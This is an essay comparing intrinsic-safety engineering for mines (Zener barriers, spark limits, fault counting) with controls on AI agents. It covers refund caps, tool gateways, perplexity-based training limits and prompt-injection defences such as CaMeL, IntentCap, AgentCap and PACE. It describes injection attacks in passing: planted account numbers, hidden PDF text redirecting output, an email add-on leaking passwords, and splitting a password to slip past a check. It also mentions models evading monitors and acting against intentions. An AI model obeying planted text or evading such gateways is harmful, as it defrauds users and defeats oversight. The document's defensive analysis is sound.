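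A safety factor is also simpler to apply here than for circuits. The loss is proportional to each of the three numbers, so a shop that can afford to lose 20,000 dollars and wants a factor of 1.5 can cut the daily count to 133, which limits the worst-case loss to 13,300 dollars. In a capacitor circuit, by contrast, a modest change in voltage can change the permitted capacitance fifteenfold.

The two days are the least certain number in the calculation. The gateway enforces the 50 dollars and the 200 refunds, but people have to notice a fault, and Knight's staff didn't catch theirs in time despite 97 emails. If a long weekend stretches the two days to four, the loss doubles. Instead of assuming two days, the shop could have the gateway stop all refunds when the total reaches 20,000 dollars, and require a person to check the account before they restart. If the staff were slow, customers would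 then wait longer for refunds, but the shop's maximum loss would not grow.

The limits also have to apply to the shop as a whole. If the software starts ten copies of the agent during a busy sale and each copy has its own allowance, the worst case rises to 200,000 dollars. The calculation covers only money that leaves through the refund tool. It leaves out, for example, customers the shop loses if the agent wrongly refuses them refunds.

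### Why email has no such ceiling

Suppose the shop also lets the agent send 200 emails a day. It could send 400 in two days, but nobody can say how much even one might cost the shop. In one email, the agent could wrongly tell the accounts department that a supplier has changed its bank details, just before a payment of 300,000 dollars is due. In another, it could attach the customer database. Iyer and Suresh Babu put sending email in their highest risk grade, alongside transferring funds and deleting files.

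A refund tool sends the money itself, and the gateway can read the amount. An email sends no money, but it can cause a loss by getting somebody else to use money or authority they already have, and the gateway has no field that shows the size of that loss.

This is the main difference between an agent and a circuit, but it is easily misstated, because a spark also releases energy that it did not supply. A cubic metre of air containing 8 per cent methane releases about 3 million joules when it burns, roughly ten billion times the minimum energy needed to ignite it, so the size of a spark does not limit the size of the explosion.

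An energy limit is possible because the spark itself has to supply the energy for ignition. A spark with too little energy will not ignite the gas, however much gas there is. The threshold depends on the gas mixture and the test conditions, so experimenters can measure it in a laboratory and engineers can use the result in any mine.

A message does not have to reach a minimum size to cause harm. The word "approved" can release a large payment or open a sluice gate if it reaches someone who has the authority to act and believes it. What it takes to convince that person depends on who they are, what procedures they follow and what they were expecting to hear. Limiting the length or number of an agent's messages therefore does not limit how much harm they can cause.

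Small actions can also build on each other, unlike weak sparks. The heat from a weak spark disperses, so a circuit well below the limit can keep sparking without bringing the gas any closer to ignition. An agent might look up a manager's name with one call, learn from another that the manager is on holiday, and then send a request in the manager's name. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that a tool harmless by itself may be dangerous in combination with others, and that their grades for individual tools do not reflect this.

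Robots partly share this problem. An arm that never exceeds its force limit could still push the button that starts a hydraulic press. The installer can keep the button out of reach, because the arm is bolted to the floor and the installer can see everything around it. This is harder with an AI agent's email tool, which can reach anyone with an email address.

A firm can restore a ceiling on the harm an agent can do by making its tool much narrower. For example, the firm could let the agent choose only an order number and have ordinary software send a fixed confirmation to the address on that order. The worst the agent could then do is send many unwanted confirmations, but it could no longer explain anything to a customer.

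Alternatively, the firm could rely on limits at the receiving end, such as a rule that two employees must confirm new bank details by telephone. This could be a very good safeguard, but the assessor would have to check the procedures of every department the agent can write to, and would usually have no way to check those of people outside the firm.

### Perplexity as a limit on the model

A limit on the model's own ability might help to fill the gap that limits on actions leave. A model too weak to write a convincing false invoice is less dangerous with an email account, though it may still make mistakes with one. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure limits of this kind. The proposal was meant to slow the development of AI at certain points, not to approve particular agents, but it is a useful test of whether a single number is enough to set such a limit.

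The yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They call this stage pretraining. To test the result, they take a new text of N tokens and record the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

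L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this prediction task. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear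 at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if the safeguards are actually required. Still, developers would choose and revise these limits themselves, whereas mine operators can't change the ignition energy of methane.

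The loss has also started to fall quickly. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the recent rate, models would pass from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks, so a safety margin of that width would give people little time.

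There is also no equivalent of an ignition curve to show developers what becomes dangerous at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without such predictions, a developer can choose a loss at which to stop but cannot show that models with a higher loss are safe.

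Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks. The figures below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), except for the cap of 0.89, which is invented to show the effect.

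| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Result under a cap of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | passes |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | passes |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | passes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | fails |

The cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, though their scores rose from 130 to 140. So a higher loss does not reliably mean a less capable model. The old 25-volt limit on British mine signalling had a similar defect, because it did not account for the coil.

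Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. The estimate used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ivanov fitted a line that predicted each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a cap left the companies with no way to improve their models except through the later stages of training. They would presumably put more effort into those stages, so the true slowdown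 could be smaller.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as does *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The model gives probability zero to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. A manufacturer can't do this with a spark test, because the tester measures the energy that ignites the gas, whereas perplexity is only correlated with the abilities that people are worried about.

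The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Such a cap could therefore make the models that comply with it more dangerous. The limit on spark energy has no obvious equivalent problem, since lowering a circuit's energy does not make its sparks more likely to ignite gas.

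Comparing companies would be difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A tester can correct for this, as Ivanov did. But while laboratories that test sparks already use the same design of apparatus, the companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

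Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing development, and would accept it as part of a larger scheme. That view is reasonable because a cap meant to buy time can be useful without separating safe models from dangerous ones, which an approval like the one for mining equipment must do.

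Kaplan would rather track a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people fear than perplexity does. But the capability score and the evasion tests both require running the model on tasks that somebody chose, so a limit on either would be a behavioural test with a pass mark.

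## Barriers that limit circuits and gateways that limit agents

A limit works only if something enforces it. Knight Capital had set a limit on its positions but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. In an intrinsically safe installation, a *barrier* often enforces the limits. This small device sits between ordinary equipment and the circuit exposed to flammable gas, and it limits the voltage and current that can pass. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a gateway that checks each tool call.

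### Inside a shunt-diode barrier

The simplest kind is the shunt-diode barrier, or Zener barrier. Eaton, which makes them, dates the idea to 1958 and its approval to 1961. A wire from the ordinary equipment passes through a fuse and then a resistor on its way to the hazardous area. At least two Zener diodes connect the wire to earth between the fuse and the resistor.

In normal use the barrier does very little. A Zener diode barely conducts until the voltage across it reaches a set value, here 28 volts. A 24-volt supply stays below that, so the current flows along the wire to the instrument. The resistor does lower the voltage somewhat. With a 300-ohm resistor, an instrument that draws 20 milliamperes gets 18 volts instead of 24.

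Suppose a wiring fault puts 250 volts on the input. The diodes conduct, send the current to earth and hold the wire at 28 volts. The current is far more than the fuse can carry, so the fuse melts and disconnects the input. The fuse protects the diodes but is too slow to prevent a spark, as the trade publication instrumentation.co.za explains. The diodes would burn out if they carried the fault current for long, so MSHA requires the fuse to melt at least ten times faster than a diode would fail. It also requires a duplicate diode in case one fails anyway. The manufacturer must seal the fuse in or put it out of reach so that nobody can fit one with a higher rating.

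The resistor sets the largest current that can reach the gas. If the two wires in the hazardous area touch, the full 28 volts drives current through the resistor alone:

I = V/R = 28/300 = 0.093 amperes, or 93 milliamperes.

The power available to heat a component depends on the component's own resistance. A dead short has no voltage across it and a broken wire carries no current, so neither receives any power. For a load of resistance r, the power is

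P = V²r/(R + r)²,

which is greatest when r equals R. The load then gets half the voltage, and

P = V²/4R = 28²/(4 × 300) = 0.65 watts.

Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, gives the same two figures for its Z728 barrier, along with a safety factor of 1.93 for the group of gases that includes hydrogen. A variant with a 235-ohm resistor can pass 120 milliamperes, and its safety factor is 1.50, the lowest that the international standard allows. In both cases, the current multiplied by the safety factor is about 180 milliamperes, presumably the ignition current at 28 volts. The manufacturer can change one resistor to supply more power and calculate how much safety margin remains.

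The barrier does not limit how much energy a coil or a long cable beyond it can store. At 93 milliamperes, a coil of 0.1 henry holds about 0.43 millijoules, which is more than enough to ignite methane, so the certificates also have to limit what an installer may connect.

The earth connection is the only part the manufacturer can't supply. Without it the diodes can't divert the current, and 250 volts could push 0.83 amperes through the resistor to any earthed metal in the hazardous area before the fuse melted. A poor connection is also dangerous. R. Stahl, a third manufacturer, requires a resistance to earth below 1 ohm. If 10 amperes of fault current flowed through 1 ohm, the barrier's earth terminal would rise to 10 volts, which would raise the wire into the hazardous area to 38 volts.

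### Why nobody has to trust the equipment behind it

A spark on the barrier's input side could ignite gas, because that side can carry as much energy as the mains can deliver. The installer therefore puts the barrier outside the hazardous area or, on a mining machine, inside an explosion-proof enclosure. MSHA also requires at least 50 millimetres between the live terminals on the two sides, since a loose wire bridging them would bypass the barrier.

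According to Eaton, a barrier's basic function is to remove the need to certify the equipment on the safe side. That equipment might be a computer, which is complex, powerful and likely to change. An assessor could hardly list every way a computer might fail, so the assessor instead assumes that it puts the worst possible voltage on the wire and checks what gets through the barrier.

The only thing the assessor still needs to know about the computer is the highest voltage it could apply. MSHA assumes 250 volts unless the manufacturer specifies a higher figure, and R. Stahl's installation drawing rules out equipment that uses or generates more than 250 volts. FM Approvals' *Examination Standard for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus and Associated Apparatus* (2021) requires a label on the device stating the maximum.

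The barrier doesn't check whether the signal makes sense. If the computer tells a valve to open at the wrong moment, the barrier passes the command on.

### What a tool gateway does

A gateway handles the model's output the way the barrier handles the computer's. In the refund example, the model produces a tool call with a tool name (refund) and arguments (order 1182 and 45 dollars). The gateway checks that the agent may use the refund tool and that the arguments have the right format. It then looks up what the customer paid for order 1182, compares the 45 dollars with the 50-dollar cap, and adds the refund to the day's total.

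If the call passes, the gateway forwards it to the payment system, using a password the model doesn't have. If it fails, the gateway returns a refusal and the model can try something else. Either way, the gateway records the call. Keeping the password from the model matters as much as the checks do, because with the password and the ability to run code, a model could contact the payment system directly, much as a loose wire could bypass a barrier.

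IMDA describes a stricter version in a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation. It lists the employee records that the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. A protected area of the computer's hardware holds the personal data, does the calculations and blocks any action outside the authorisation. The agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons for any flagged claims. Even an attacker who took complete control of the model couldn't make it reveal salaries, because it never receives them.

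### Which controls need the model's cooperation

IMDA divides controls for agents into two groups. The first contains structural and rule-based controls, which follow logic fixed in advance. The second contains model-based controls, which use a model to make the judgement, and prompt-layer controls, which are instructions to the agent. The refund agent could have all four kinds of control.

| Control | Example | Does it hold if the agent follows a planted instruction? |
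|---|---|---|
| Structural | The agent has no tool for changing bank details | Yes |
| Rule-based | The gateway rejects refunds above 50 dollars | Yes |
| Model-based | A second model reads outgoing messages for signs of fraud | Only if the text does not fool the second model too |
| Prompt-layer | The instructions tell the agent to refund only damaged goods | No |

Only the first two resemble a barrier. IMDA recommends them especially for high-risk actions, and adds that prompt-layer controls tend to vary between users, whereas an organisation can define a system-level rule once for everyone. If an agent must follow a set procedure, building the sequence into the software is more robust than describing it in the prompt.

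IMDA does not dismiss the second group, because some risks are hard to reduce to a rule. Harmful content takes so many forms that a model may recognise it better than a list of forbidden words could. In the refund example, no field in the tool call shows whether the goods were really damaged.

### Who chose the recipient?

The gateway described so far can check the amount of a payment but not its recipient. If an attacker writes an account number into an invoice and the agent pays that account, the call passes because the tool is permitted and the amount is under the cap.

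*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result in a named repository (a shared store for code). Hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools can exclude particular websites, but it cannot express the rule that text from a PDF must never determine where the report goes. The report can also go to the wrong repository without an attacker, if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

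Much of the recent work on this problem builds on CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other reads emails, documents and web pages and extracts values from them, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. Text planted in a document may therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

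Writing the program first works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With the Qwen model, CaMeL cut the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 48 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 63 to 35 per cent. On the AgentDyn benchmark, it completed no tasks with two of the three models and under 4 per cent with the third. With the other two models on AgentDojo, it completed more tasks but let through 28 and 36 per cent of the most effective attacks. Those attack rates are surprisingly high for such a design, and *PACE* presents a competing system, so they may partly reflect how CaMeL was set up.

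Zheng and colleagues also track sources, but they do so for each field of a tool call. In their system, IntentCap, only the user's request can supply a destination, only the workflow instructions can supply the procedure, and only the tool's definition can supply the format. Documents and tool results can supply data, such as the text of the report. A language model follows these rules to propose a narrow, short-lived permission, and ordinary software accepts or rejects it.

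IntentCap accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-related events taken from four benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that IntentCap refuses unsafe actions because it keeps the sources separate, but the evaluation used replayed events and did not measure how often an attack on a live agent would succeed.

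### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A gateway can also hide a dangerous tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Suresh Babu proposed a way to do this, called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, in June 2026. Each tool has a contract that states what the tool does, which facts must hold before it can run, which facts it establishes, what it costs to use, how risky it is, and which *authorization variables* it needs. These variables are facts that show someone has approved the action. For example, the tool that sends email needs the variable "recipient confirmed".

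Before each step, the software decides which tools to show the model:

1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the present state to the goal.
2. It picks out the tools in that sequence that could run next.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorization variables are not yet set.
4. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can set a missing variable, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no trusted tool can do that, it stops and asks for help.

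The search in the first step adds a penalty for risk, which is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The total for a sequence is

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk,

where each tool costs 1 and the operator chooses λ according to how much risk to accept. At the default λ of 2, a single high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software prefers a route of four low-risk tools, which scores 4. At a λ of 0.5 the high-risk tool scores only 3 and wins. The third step then hides it, because nobody has authorised it, and the agent gets stuck. This happened in 20 of the 182 test tasks.

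A badly chosen penalty therefore makes the agent less useful but doesn't let it do anything dangerous, because the authorization check works separately. This separation matters because the penalties rank tools but, unlike millijoules, don't measure how close an action is to causing harm. Iyer and Suresh Babu chose a penalty of 4 so that one high-risk action would count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also have done that.

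The tests used a registry of 100 tools and 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. Each task had three versions of a planted instruction, making 240 attacks. In the main tests the agent was a simple program instead of a language model, and it always obeyed a planted instruction if it could see the right tool. This is equivalent to putting 250 volts on the barrier, because an attack that fails against an agent that always obeys should fail against any model.

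| Tools shown to the agent | Average number of medium-risk and high-risk tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The 10 that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those able to run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next, without the authorization check | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. The keyword method showed the agent fewer tools, hiding about nine-tenths of the risky ones, but stopped none of the attacks. The 25 per cent in the fourth row reflects the test design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and should not be read as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

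Iyer and Suresh Babu then repeated the comparison of the last two methods with seven commercial language models. All seven had identical rates, 25 per cent without the authorization check and zero with it. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because, where possible, the test software forced the model to choose one of the few tools it could see. The check increased token use by about 17 per cent per task, because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to get authorization.

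All of this depends on who can set an authorization variable. Iyer and Suresh Babu allow only trusted sources to set one: the user's own confirmation, tools that verify something, and checks by the system. A tool that copies or summarises outside material may never do so. They tested what happens when this rule fails, using 240 attacks in which the planted text set the variable itself. The success rate rose from zero to 25 per cent, the same as without the authorization check. A barrier likewise gives no protection without its earth connection, even if all its other parts work.

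The rule may be hard to keep in practice. In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email can also set the variables that permit sending a reply or deleting the message. Iyer and Suresh Babu specify that it sets them based on verified metadata or an explicit action by the user, never the text of the email. But because the same tool handles the attacker's words and grants permission, a single programming mistake could let those words influence what is permitted.

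The method also leaves a gap after authorization. Once the email tool is visible, planted text can still influence what the message says or whom it goes to.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) is designed to close that gap by checking the arguments as well as the tool. It places a policy engine and a separate gateway between the agent and its tools. The policy engine decides whether to permit each call and, if it does, issues a signed token for one action on one resource. The token expires quickly and works only a set number of times. The gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

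In the example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The policy also marks the recipient as a protected argument. The software records which values came from the user's request and which came from untrusted text, and it refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. If the user names the recipient, the payment can go through even if the name also appears in a document.

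The policy engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8. Every refused call or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. After two anomalies the agent loses its permission to write, and after three the system isolates it. The bank's policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so after one refused call an agent with the default settings would need 79 normal actions to regain that score and pay anyone again. The trust score has no counterpart in a barrier, since it is based on the agent's behaviour.

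Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent. They also ran 97 AgentDojo tasks and 51 InjecAgent tasks without attacks to measure how much the checks reduced usefulness.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
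| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The losses are three and seven tasks out of 97, and two and one out of 51. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so the differences between these small losses mean little. They also wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, although they did not change the policies once testing began. A company that couldn't foresee what its staff would ask for might block more legitimate work.

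Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only tried to make the agent say something, which a gateway for tool calls can't prevent. In others, the policy didn't mark the relevant argument as protected, or the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Suresh and Gao call the last two kinds policy gaps, because the software enforced the policy correctly.

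### PACE

Li and colleagues argue that an organisation sometimes has to check every call to a tool, even if it inspected the tool carefully before letting the agent use it. They imagine an add-on for sending email that consists of code and written instructions to the model. Both versions of the add-on have the same code, but the honest one instructs the model to fill in a fixed template, while the malicious one instructs it to copy a password into the message. If the inspection cannot distinguish the two, a sound approval process has to keep checking the emails that either one sends.

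PACE therefore decides immediately before a tool runs, when the actual arguments are known. It makes two checks. The path check traces whether untrusted text or secret data could influence a harmful effect of the call, and looks for a link it can cut. The effect check lists what the call would do and compares this with the permissions derived from the user's request, including permitted recipients and budget.

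Li and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, a call cannot complete a path from a protected source to an unsafe effect if both checks accept it and the software carries out the cut. However, they tested a different version, and a mining assessor would not accept test results from one circuit as evidence for another. When the effect check approves a call that the path check blocked, the tested version can restore it. It can also make certain repairs to a call without checking the result again.

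Across eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 48 per cent to zero with Qwen, from almost 100 to 5 per cent with DeepSeek, and from 100 to 8 per cent with a GPT model. The share of tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points in each case. The weakest result was on a version of InjecAgent with the GPT model, where 31 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 51 per cent without a defence.

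Another experiment, on 1,167 cases with Qwen, shows why Li and colleagues loosened the design. They switched each check on and off, along with a third component that reduces needless refusals.

| Parts in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
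| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Both checks and the third component | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks mainly by blocking most of the agent's calls. On AgentDyn it proposed blocking 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or 88 per cent. The system never altered a call there to make it safe, so tasks succeeded only when the effect check restored calls that the path check had blocked. Even the complete system halved the number of tasks completed on this subset of AgentDyn, though it lost only about three points on the full benchmark with the same model. Li and colleagues note that the subset contains a different mix of tasks. An organisation using PACE could therefore see a slight or severe loss, depending on what its agents do.

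### How far the likeness holds

A 300-ohm resistor with 28 volts across it passes 93 milliamperes, whatever the signal represents. A gateway is most like the resistor when it compares a number in a tool call with a cap or withholds a tool altogether. The gateway is still software and could contain a mistake, but the code for such a check can be short enough for an assessor to read in full, and engineers can sometimes prove that the code enforces its policy.

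Such a proof would not show that the policy permits the right things. An inspector who suspects that a barrier contains the wrong resistor can measure it, but no instrument can check a policy this way. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that looks for contradictions in AgentCap policies, and it found two rules in a customer service policy that together made it impossible to delete a customer. That mistake would only have annoyed the staff, but an unlabelled field can let an attacker choose who gets paid. Leaving the policy to a model also has drawbacks. Progent, an earlier system, has the model write a policy for each task. In the same tests with GPT-4o, it completed 60 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 75 per cent for AgentCap. Its policies often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated.

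Many calls also can't be judged harmful or harmless by themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes file 13. The same call could be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. To tell the difference, a gateway would have to know which text led the model to act, and that information is buried inside a neural network. AgentCap and PACE approximate it by comparing the values in a call with the text the agent has read. PACE can recognise a password that the agent has converted into another standard encoding, but it misses one that the agent has split into pieces. A barrier doesn't have to decode the signal, because a current heats a wire by the same amount whatever message it carries.

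Gateways also face attackers who can study their rules, whereas barriers face electrical faults, which aren't deliberate. The assessor of a barrier knows that the highest voltage is the worst input, but dangerous calls to a gateway don't lie at one end of a scale. Iyer and Suresh Babu avoid this problem for hidden tools by testing with an obedient agent, since no wording can make an agent call a tool that the software won't run. No similar test exists for the arguments of a permitted call, so the evidence there depends on how thoroughly people have searched for attacks. Li and colleagues used a program to search for new attacks on 30 forbidden actions, with up to 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 per cent. Suresh and Gao leave testing AgentCap against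 attackers who adapt to it for future work.

Computer-use agents are the hardest case for a gateway because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. An instruction to click at a point on the screen contains no amount or recipient, so the gateway would have to interpret the screen to know whether the click confirmed a payment. The organisation would do better to put the limit downstream of the gateway, for example in the permissions of the account the browser logs in with.

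## Which failures an approval must assume

A shunt-diode barrier has a second diode in case the first one fails. In fault analysis, an assessor decides how many such failures a circuit must survive and which ones are too unlikely to consider. The assessor assumes that parts have failed where it does the most harm, rather than estimating how often they fail, and then checks whether the circuit could ignite the gas. This method carries over to AI agents better than the energy limit does, though attackers can violate an assumption it relies on.

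### The worst normal state

The assessor starts with a circuit in which nothing has failed, but assumes worst-case supply voltage and component values. For equipment on mains power, MSHA assumes a supply 20 per cent above nominal voltage. It also assumes that every component is at the more dangerous end of its tolerance. *Countable vs Non-countable Faults*, an explanation of the rules by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a 100-ohm resistor with a tolerance of 1 per cent, which counts as 99 ohms.

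Normal operation also includes damaged cables. Field wiring is the wiring that the user installs between pieces of equipment, often without an enclosure. MSHA expects this wiring to be damaged in use, so the assessor may break, short, reverse or earth any number of the wires without counting any of this as a fault. The international standard IEC 60079-11, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres Part 11 Equipment Protection by Intrinsic Safety "i"* (2024), similarly requires the assessor to put the most dangerous possible load on the circuit's terminals, which may be a short circuit or no load at all.

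"Normal" here covers any condition, including a malfunction, that is likely enough in service that the circuit has to tolerate it all the time.

### One fault, then two

Next, the assessor applies one fault, and then two together. A component may fail as a short circuit, as a break, or at any resistance in between. If one failure causes others, they all count as one fault. For example, if a diode shorts and the extra current burns out a resistor, the assessor has used one fault and still has another to apply elsewhere.

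Under MSHA's rules, the assessor can assume at most two faults at once in the whole system, however many pieces of equipment it contains, but can try any number of different pairs. Fifty parts make 1,225 pairs, even if each part can fail in only one way. In its guide, MSHA answers an applicant whose circuit board failed again after they corrected the two unsafe places the investigator had pointed out. The investigator had given those places as examples, because a crowded board has too many combinations to write down. MSHA advises leaving enough space between all the conductors so that most of the combinations never arise.

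The international standard has three levels of protection, which differ mainly in how many faults the assessor applies.

| Level | Countable faults applied | Safety factor on voltage or current |
|---|---|---|
| ia | None, then one, then two | 1.5 with none or one, 1.0 with two |
| ib | None, then one | 1.5 |
| ic | None | 1.0 |

A mine or factory chooses a level based on how often it expects explosive gas. AEMT (2026), a trade association, gives the inside of a storage tank as an example of a place for ia. US mine approval always assumes two faults, so ia is its nearest equivalent, according to *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* (Homce, Waynert and colleagues). US mine approval has no counterpart to ib or ic.

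### Faults that cost nothing

The table includes only *countable* faults. The assessor can also apply any number of *non-countable* faults at all three levels. The rule for spacing conductors illustrates the difference.

If two bare copper tracks on an uncoated circuit board have 30 volts between them, the required gap is 2 millimetres for US mines and for levels ia and ib.

| Gap between the tracks | How the assessor treats it |
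|---|---|
| 2 mm or more | The tracks never touch |
| From 0.67 mm (one third) up to 2 mm | The tracks may touch, which counts as one fault |
| Under 0.67 mm | The tracks already touch, if that makes the circuit more dangerous |

The assessor must therefore assume that a board with twenty gaps of half a millimetre has twenty short circuits, before counting any other faults. The designer can't argue that twenty simultaneous failures are improbable, because the rules treat gaps that small as no separation. If nothing keeps dust off the bare tracks, MSHA treats every gap on the board as too small. But a suitable coating, such as varnish, reduces the required distance at 30 volts to 0.7 millimetres, so coating the board may fix the problem.

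### Parts that assessors accept as not failing

If every part could fail in every way, hardly any circuit would pass. MSHA therefore exempts *protective components*, which are so unlikely to fail dangerously that the assessor can leave them out of the fault analysis. The current-limiting resistor in a barrier is a good example. It has to be of a type whose resistance rises when it fails, and it must either pass a test or run at no more than two-thirds of its rated power in the worst case. In a barrier with 28 volts and 300 ohms, a short circuit at the output makes the resistor dissipate

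P = V²/R = 28²/300 = 2.6 watts,

so the manufacturer needs a resistor rated for at least 3.9 watts. It can still fail by breaking, but then no current flows and the gas is safe. If the manufacturer used a resistor that didn't meet the construction rules, Analog Devices explains, all of its failures would become non-countable. The assessor could then short it out for nothing, and the barrier would no longer limit the current.

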